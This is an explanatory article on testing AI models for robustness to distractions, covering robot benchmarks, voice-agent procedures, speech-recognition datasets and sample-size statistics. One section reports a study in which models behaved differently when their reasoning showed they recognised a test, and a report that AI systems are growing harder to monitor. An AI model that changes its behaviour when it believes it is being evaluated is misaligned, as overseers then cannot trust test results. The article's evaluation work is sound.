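Another way to rank models is to test them on real robots and let conditions vary. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had people at seven universities test seven models on the same type of robot. Each person chose a scene and a task, then ran two models one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which models they were. The person scored each model's progress from 0 to 100 and said which did better.

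To produce a reference ranking, the testers also ran the other five models on the task in each of the 612 comparisons, for a total of 4,284 trials. Rankings calculated from the paired comparisons matched the reference better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per model, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This supports using varied tasks, but the check favoured the paired comparisons because they took place in the same scenes as the reference trials and supplied two of every seven of those trials. A fairer check would use the comparisons from some universities to predict the ranking at the others.

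In one RoboArena comparison, two models both closed a drawer most of the way. One went straight to the drawer, while the other got distracted by plastic food on the way and came back later. Their progress scores were equal, but the tester preferred the direct one. RoboArena can record that kind of distraction without anyone planning it, but nobody ran the same model without the food, so we can't tell how much the food affected its performance. As Atreya and colleagues acknowledge, the design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Finding out what disturbs a model therefore calls for a controlled test, though RoboArena is useful for choosing between models.

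### How the choice of models and tasks raises a correlation

The models in SIMPLER ranged from one at the start of its training to fully trained ones, and almost any test would separate those. A correlation across such a set is weak evidence that the test can rank two good models. The same caution applies to speech, where models ranked in broadly the same order on synthetic and natural sound. Researchers can check by recalculating the correlation with only the models a buyer would seriously consider.

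Combining tasks can raise a correlation in the same way. *H2RBench* (2026) compares simulated and real success for four methods on several tasks. Rankings based on only four methods per task are unstable, so *H2RBench* calculates one correlation from all 16 pairs of scores. Suppose every method scores about 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, both in simulation and on the real robot. The combined correlation will be close to 1 even if the simulation ranks the methods backwards within each task. *H2RBench* also calculates the MMRV within each task, which would reveal the reversed rankings.

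### When developers tune models to the simulation

A correlation between simulated and real performance, measured on one set of models, can disappear once developers start training for the simulated test. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its average on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same program generated the training and test scenes, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that program. Only trials on a real robot could show how much of the gain carries over.

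A little tuning can improve the match between simulated and real results. *A Practical Recipe* trained its models on a few demonstrations from REALM so that they would no longer fail merely because the simulated scenes looked unfamiliar. The average rank correlation with the real robot rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Some models' simulated success fell on some tasks, so the better match didn't simply come from higher scores. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best match. With 20, the models' simulated ranking was still fairly accurate, but their pattern of weaknesses in simulation matched the real one less closely than before any tuning. The study attributes this to the models overfitting to the simple simulated scenes, where they stopped reacting to changes, such as reworded instructions, that still affected them on the real robot.

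The damage is greater when only some developers tune their models. In the example with A, B and C, suppose C's developers train it on the laboratory scenes until its laboratory score rises from 30% to 85%, while its real score stays at 26%. The correlation falls from 0.99 to −0.93, and the MMRV rises from 0.027 to 0.43. A buyer who relied on the old correlation would choose C, the model with the lowest real score.

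## How to build a distraction test that resembles use

A company that sells one assistant needs to know how often that product will fail its customers, and why, so its test doesn't have to cover every model and setting. In September 2026, Ivry and colleagues proposed a procedure for testing voice agents this way, called TRACE after its five steps: task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects. They wrote it for noise and other damage to sound, but most of it also works for distractors, and for pictures and screens.

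### TRACE and the package for fifteen Oak Street

The example is a request to an assistant that orders deliveries: "Please send a package to fifteen Oak Street."

1. Task: Before running anything, the tester defines success. Here it is exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, within limits on time and the number of turns. The agent must not place a wrong order, even if it cancels the order later, or guess a number that the user hasn't given, even if the guess is right.
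2. Recording: The tester picks recordings that represent the product's users and their requests, and notes any echo or microphone effects already in them. In the example, the tester also marks where the word "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. Acoustics: The tester keeps the original and changes one thing in a copy. Here silence replaces "fifteen", as if the connection had dropped for a moment. The tester then checks that nothing else in the recording or the conversation gives the number away.
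4. Comparison: The same agent attempts the task with each version, with the same settings and a fresh conversation each time. A simulated user follows the same rule in both runs, either supplying the number when asked or giving up.
5. Effects: The tester counts successes, prohibited actions and the extra turns that the user needed, then compares the two versions.

The table shows the results for ten recordings.

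| | Original | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with the right order | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Included a prohibited action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Succeeded (right order, nothing prohibited) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Extra turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Ivry and colleagues made up these counts to show how the scoring works. They have not yet tried TRACE on real agents, so nobody knows whether it would find failures that other tests miss.

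In the one failure with the original recording, the agent ordered a delivery to the wrong address, then cancelled it and placed the right order when the user objected. A check of the final order alone would pass that conversation. With the number removed, four conversations count as failures. In two of them, the agent guessed the number and happened to be right. In the other two, it asked for the number and the user gave up. A developer should report those two separately, because the agent was right to ask.

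The extra turns matter because an agent could get a perfect success rate with patient users by asking a question like "Did you say fifteen?" after every request. It would look robust to disturbances, but the constant questions would annoy users.

The example is easier than real use because the simulated user's replies have no added noise. In a café, the grinder may still be running when the customer repeats the number. Ivry and colleagues acknowledge that a test with noise only in the first request may miss failures caused by noise in later replies. A tester can add a version in which the noise continues through the whole conversation.

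### When the right answer stays the same

Removing the number tests how an agent handles missing evidence, not distraction. Small changes to the same recording produce different tests with different right answers:

| Change to the recording | Right response |
|---|---|
| A neighbour talks about the weather | Order for number 15 |
| A neighbour says "fifty" | Order for number 15 |
| The user adds "Sorry, make that fifty" | Order for number 50 |
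| Silence or noise hides the number | Ask for the number |

The first two changes add distractors, so the correct answer stays the same. The neighbour's "fifty" is the harder of the two. Ivry and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants mistook another speaker's interjection for a correction by the user.

The third change, in which the user switches to a different number, is a control. An agent that ignored everything after "fifteen" would pass both distraction tests, like the robot models that ignored their instructions, but it would fail the control. The same is true of an agent that placed the order before the user had finished speaking.

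In the last row, asking is right only if the agent can't work out the number from the rest of the recording or from earlier in the conversation. If the user has just said "the same address as last time", the agent may be able to look it up.

The same distinctions apply to screens. An agent buying boots should ignore an advertisement for socks but change its plan when a notice shows that the boots are sold out. If a dialog requires a choice between two saved cards, the agent may need to ask the user which one to charge.

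Some cases are hard to classify. If the neighbour sounds like the user, even a person might not know whose "fifty" it was. The tester can give the disturbed recording to several people who haven't heard the original. If nearly all of them say "fifteen", that is still the correct answer. If they disagree, the agent should ask. A multiple-choice test needs an option such as "Not enough evidence" for these cases, or the model has to guess.

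### Finding out which disturbances occur

Published tests rarely measure how often disturbances happen, but a company can find this out for its own product from logs, diaries and recordings.

Logs are the cheapest source of data. They can show how often people repeat a request, correct an order or give up, and software can estimate how noisy each recording is. But a log usually starts only when the assistant detects that someone is talking to it, so requests it misses are left out. Suppose customers make 100 requests in quiet rooms and 100 in noisy places, and the assistant detects 98 of the quiet requests and 70 of the noisy ones. Noisy places then account for 42% of the 168 logged requests, although their true share is 50%.

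Logged conversations can also supply test items. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue each one from the same point. When a model uses a tool, another language model simulates the tool's response using the original session's records. OpenAI uses this method to look for misbehaviour, but a tester could adapt it to test distraction by having the same model continue the same conversation with and without an added disturbance.

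Diaries can cover what logs leave out, such as a request that someone put off until they got home. People tend to forget ordinary disturbances, so a few questions right after each request will give a better count than a summary at the end of the week. An app can also prompt participants at random times to note what they can hear. These prompts measure how common a disturbance is during the day, which may differ from how common it is when people use the assistant.

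Field recordings supply details that people can't report, such as the signal-to-noise ratio. The recorded requests should be sampled at random rather than picked from the places that seem most interesting. If 20 of 400 sampled requests have a conversation nearby, the estimated share is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 8%. The interval should be wider if the 400 requests come from only a few people, since each person tends to use the assistant in the same places. A disturbance that never appears in the sample could still affect almost 1% of requests, so a tester may want to add rare but serious disturbances to the test, such as a smoke alarm.

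Consent is harder to obtain for sound than for most other data. The user can agree to a recording, but the people at the next table haven't agreed, and the law in some places requires consent from everyone in a private conversation. The device could save only the noise level and the number of voices, or the tester could note what kind of conversation took place and have actors record a similar one in the same café. Participants should be able to delete recordings, and the tester should count how many they delete and in what settings. If people mostly delete recordings with family members talking, nearby talk will look too rare in the remaining sample.

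### WildASR separates the causes of errors

One way to gather material for a test is to start with recordings of real people, as Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *Back to Basics*. Their benchmark, WildASR, covers speech recognition in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They divided it by cause: where the person is speaking, who is speaking, and what they say.

The first group pairs each recording with altered copies of it, for example with added echo or the sound quality of a phone line. The table shows the average word error rates of seven recognisers in English, for sentences read aloud and for conversation.

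| Disturbance | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Speaker far from the microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline phone | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Distortion from sound that is too loud | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The bursts of noise barely affected the recognition of sentences read aloud, but they raised the error rate in conversation by almost 68 percentage points. A tester who used only sentences read aloud would have ranked the bursts among the least harmful disturbances. The recognisers may have invented words during the bursts.

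The other two groups aren't matched pairs. They contain different speakers, including children, older adults and people with accents, and different kinds of speech, including very short remarks and sentences that break off.

Tay and colleagues also made synthetic versions of the child speech recordings, using the same words. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. They attribute the difference to the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation, which the synthetic voices lacked. A company that expects children to use its product therefore needs to test it on recordings of real children.

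People who listened to samples from WildASR had an average error rate of only 4.7%, so most of the speech was still intelligible.

Two of their other methods are useful for building a test. The first is to increase a disturbance in steps instead of choosing one strength. As they added echo, Qwen2-Audio's average error rate rose gradually, but its 90th-percentile error rate, which the worst tenth of recordings exceeded, rose faster. They suggest finding the point where the 90th-percentile rate starts to climb steeply. Beyond that point, an assistant could ask the user to repeat the request.

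The second method is to vary the wording of the instructions. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same instruction to transcribe speech. The wording hardly mattered in English, but for Chinese child speech the standard deviation of the error rate was 46.1 percentage points. A tester should therefore use the product's actual instructions and keep them identical in the clean and disturbed conditions.

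WildASR leaves out overlapping speakers, so it can't test for the neighbour's "fifty". It also doesn't measure how often people encounter each condition.

### SONIC-O1 starts with natural recordings

*SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) uses about 60 hours of real audio and video with no added disturbances. The 231 YouTube videos show job interviews, court hearings, medical consultations, restaurant service and other everyday events. Models had to summarise the videos, find when particular events happened and answer multiple-choice questions that included a "Not enough evidence" option.

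Natural material is not necessarily a fair sample of use. Radwan and colleagues began with 2,237 search results, of which 1,794 were licensed for sharing. They then removed heavily edited videos and those with poor sound or pictures, required a minimum number of views, and took at most 25 videos per topic. These rules are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove many of the recordings that a distraction test needs most. Radwan and colleagues describe the result as diagnostic, not representative of the population.

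*When AI watches and listens* (Radwan and Raza, 2026) considers, among other uses, an online hiring platform that asks applicants to record their answers. Some applicants will record while a flatmate is vacuuming, and a collection of recordings chosen for clear sound can't show how a model would treat these applicants.

Natural recordings also make it hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 40.9% at locating events in videos with Indigenous people and 19.5% in videos with Black people. Radwan and colleagues didn't control for background noise, accent or picture quality, so any of these could have contributed to the gap. The groups also differ greatly in size.

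Removing the sound from a natural video doesn't create a clean condition either, because the soundtrack contains much of the evidence as well as any distracting noise. On three of the topics, Qwen3-Omni answered 61.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly from the pictures alone and 71.9% with the soundtrack.

A company can combine the two methods. It can use unfiltered field recordings to find out what people ask for and what disturbs them. It can then take requests that people made in quiet moments and add disturbances recorded in similar places. The requests will be natural, and each will have a clean version.

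### Weighting each condition by its frequency

With an accuracy and a frequency for each condition, the tester can estimate accuracy in use:

expected accuracy in use = Σ (frequency of the condition × accuracy in the condition)

The frequencies must add up to 100%, so each request must belong to exactly one condition. In this example, one customer mostly uses a delivery assistant at home and another works in a café. The figures are made up.

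| Condition | Accuracy | Share of requests, home | Share of requests, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Steady noise | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Nearby conversation | 50% | 5% | 50% |

For the customer at home, expected accuracy is 0.80 × 90% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 86.5%. For the customer in the café, using the same assistant, it is 0.20 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.50 × 50% = 67%. A plain average of the three accuracies is 73%, which is too low for the first customer and too high for the second.

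The frequencies can also determine which product is better. Suppose a second assistant scores 87% in quiet, 82% in steady noise and 65% with a nearby conversation. Its expected accuracy is slightly lower than the first assistant's at home, at about 85%, but much higher in the café, at 74.5%.

Some of these numbers need more careful measurement than others. An error of 10 points in the accuracy with nearby conversation would change expected accuracy by half a point for the customer at home and by 5 points in the café. The frequencies matter too. If the true share of nearby conversation at home could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, with the quiet share making up the difference, expected accuracy there could vary by 2 points.

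Conditions and tasks are often correlated. If people order deliveries at home but mainly set timers in cafés, accuracy on café deliveries gets too much weight. The tester then has to count combinations, such as timers in steady noise, and test each common one. The same formula works for wrong orders and extra turns, which are worth calculating separately because sending a package to the wrong street is worse than repeating a question.

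### Testing combinations

In a café, steady noise and a nearby conversation usually occur together. A test needs to combine them, because the combined losses in earlier tests were sometimes smaller and sometimes larger than the separate losses implied.

The simplest design for two disturbances has four conditions: neither, each one alone, and both. With the accuracies above, relative robustness is 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89 for noise and 50 ÷ 90 = 0.56 for conversation. If the two acted independently, accuracy with both would be about 44% (90% × 0.89 × 0.56). A measured accuracy of 30% would suggest that each makes the other more harmful.

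The number of conditions doubles with each added disturbance. For four disturbances, such as noise, conversation, distance from the phone and a poor connection, a tester can choose among these designs:

| Design | Conditions | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, then each disturbance alone | 5 | The effect of each one |
| Clean, then every group of three | 5 | Whether any pair might cause trouble, but not which pair |
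| Clean, each one alone and every pair | 11 | The effect of each one and of each pair |
| Every combination | 16 | All of these, and the effects of larger groups |

The second design is useful for a quick search for problems. Every pair of disturbances occurs together in two conditions, so a problem with any pair has two chances to appear. If accuracy drops sharply in some conditions, the tester can run further tests to find the cause.

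Field data can shorten the list of combinations to test, because some hardly ever happen. But the data must record which disturbances occur in the same request. If we know only that noise affects 30% of requests and conversation affects 50%, the two could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 30% of requests.

A four-condition design can also test a fix. Ivry and colleagues suggest trying a program that isolates the user's voice, and running the original and disturbed recordings with and without it. The developer should record the delay as well as the success rate. The original recordings are necessary because the program may damage clear speech. They also show whether a gain is specific to the disturbance, which the phone agent's gain from checking before each action was not.

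### How many requests to test

With matched pairs, only requests whose outcome changes provide evidence about the direction of the effect. *McNemar's test* compares the number that change from success to failure with the number that change the other way, treating each change like one of the coin tosses described earlier.

By that standard, the ten pairs in the Oak Street example would be very weak evidence even if they were real. At a minimum, three successes became failures and no failures became successes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

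To choose a sample size, the tester needs a guess at two shares: requests *lost*, which succeed only in the clean condition, and requests *gained*, which succeed only with the disturbance. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

number of pairs ≈ 7.85 × (lost + gained) ÷ (lost − gained)²

Suppose that in a trial run of 50 requests, a nearby conversation causes 6 losses (12%) and 2 gains (4%). The formula gives 7.85 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08², which is about 196 pairs, or 392 runs. A trial run this small gives only a rough estimate, so planning for more pairs is wise. If the true shares were 10% and 6%, the drop would be half as large and the test would need four times as many pairs, about 785.

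Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and finds 25 losses and 9 gains. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The net loss is 16 requests, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14 points. This is strong evidence that the conversation does harm, but how much is uncertain.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If 10 people each recorded 20 requests, one person with a quiet voice could account for many of the losses. If the changes in outcome for the same person's requests had a correlation of just 0.05, the tester would need 1.95 times as many pairs (1 + 19 × 0.05) as if they were independent. With two requests from each of 100 people, the tester would need only 5% more. Adding speakers therefore usually helps more than adding requests from the same speakers.

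Testing many disturbances increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten harmless disturbances and a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears harmful is about 40% if the tests are independent. The tester can reduce this risk by naming the most important comparison in advance and checking any surprising result with new requests.

### When a model recognises a test

An input that looks contrived may change a model's behaviour because the model recognises it as a test. In an OpenAI study, six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse at respecting warnings in a safety test than in comparable real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly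 guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a distraction test, a model might similarly take a neighbour's "fifty" for a planted trick and ignore it more carefully than it would in a real café. Testers can look for mentions of being tested in a model's reasoning and score those items separately. That check may become less reliable, because several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Both sources are about alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend, rather than distraction, so they can't show how much recognising a test would change the results of a distraction test.

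### Checking the result on a held-back field sample

The final check compares the laboratory prediction with real use. Before building the test, the company sets aside a random sample of field recordings that nobody uses to develop the test or the assistant. Soon after making their requests, users confirm what they wanted, which supplies the right answers. The company then writes down its prediction and runs the assistant on the sample.

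Suppose the predicted accuracy for customers at home is 86.5%, and the assistant gets 312 of 400 held-back requests right, or 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed accuracy runs from about 74% to 82%, so sampling error in the field sample is unlikely to explain the gap.

Nearby conversation can't explain most of the shortfall either. It was expected in 5% of requests, with 50% accuracy on those, so even if the assistant failed all of them, overall accuracy would drop by only another 2.5 points. Unless conversations are much more common than the company thought, the main problem must be in the quiet or steadily noisy requests. If accuracy on quiet requests is 82% instead of 90%, people may be asking for harder things than the test contains, and adding more distractors to the laboratory test wouldn't correct that.

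A company comparing several assistants should check whether the test gives them the same scores and ranking as actual use, and how large any ranking mistakes are. In its study of warnings, OpenAI found that models scored lower on the test than in use, but those that did better on the test also tended to do better in use.

The sample is a useful test only until developers use it to improve the assistant. Once they have listened to the failed requests and changed the assistant to handle them, they need a new sample to test whether the changes help with requests they haven't heard. Li and colleagues, whose overview calls for more tests of selective attention, recommend keeping parts of an evaluation confidential and refreshing its content from time to time.
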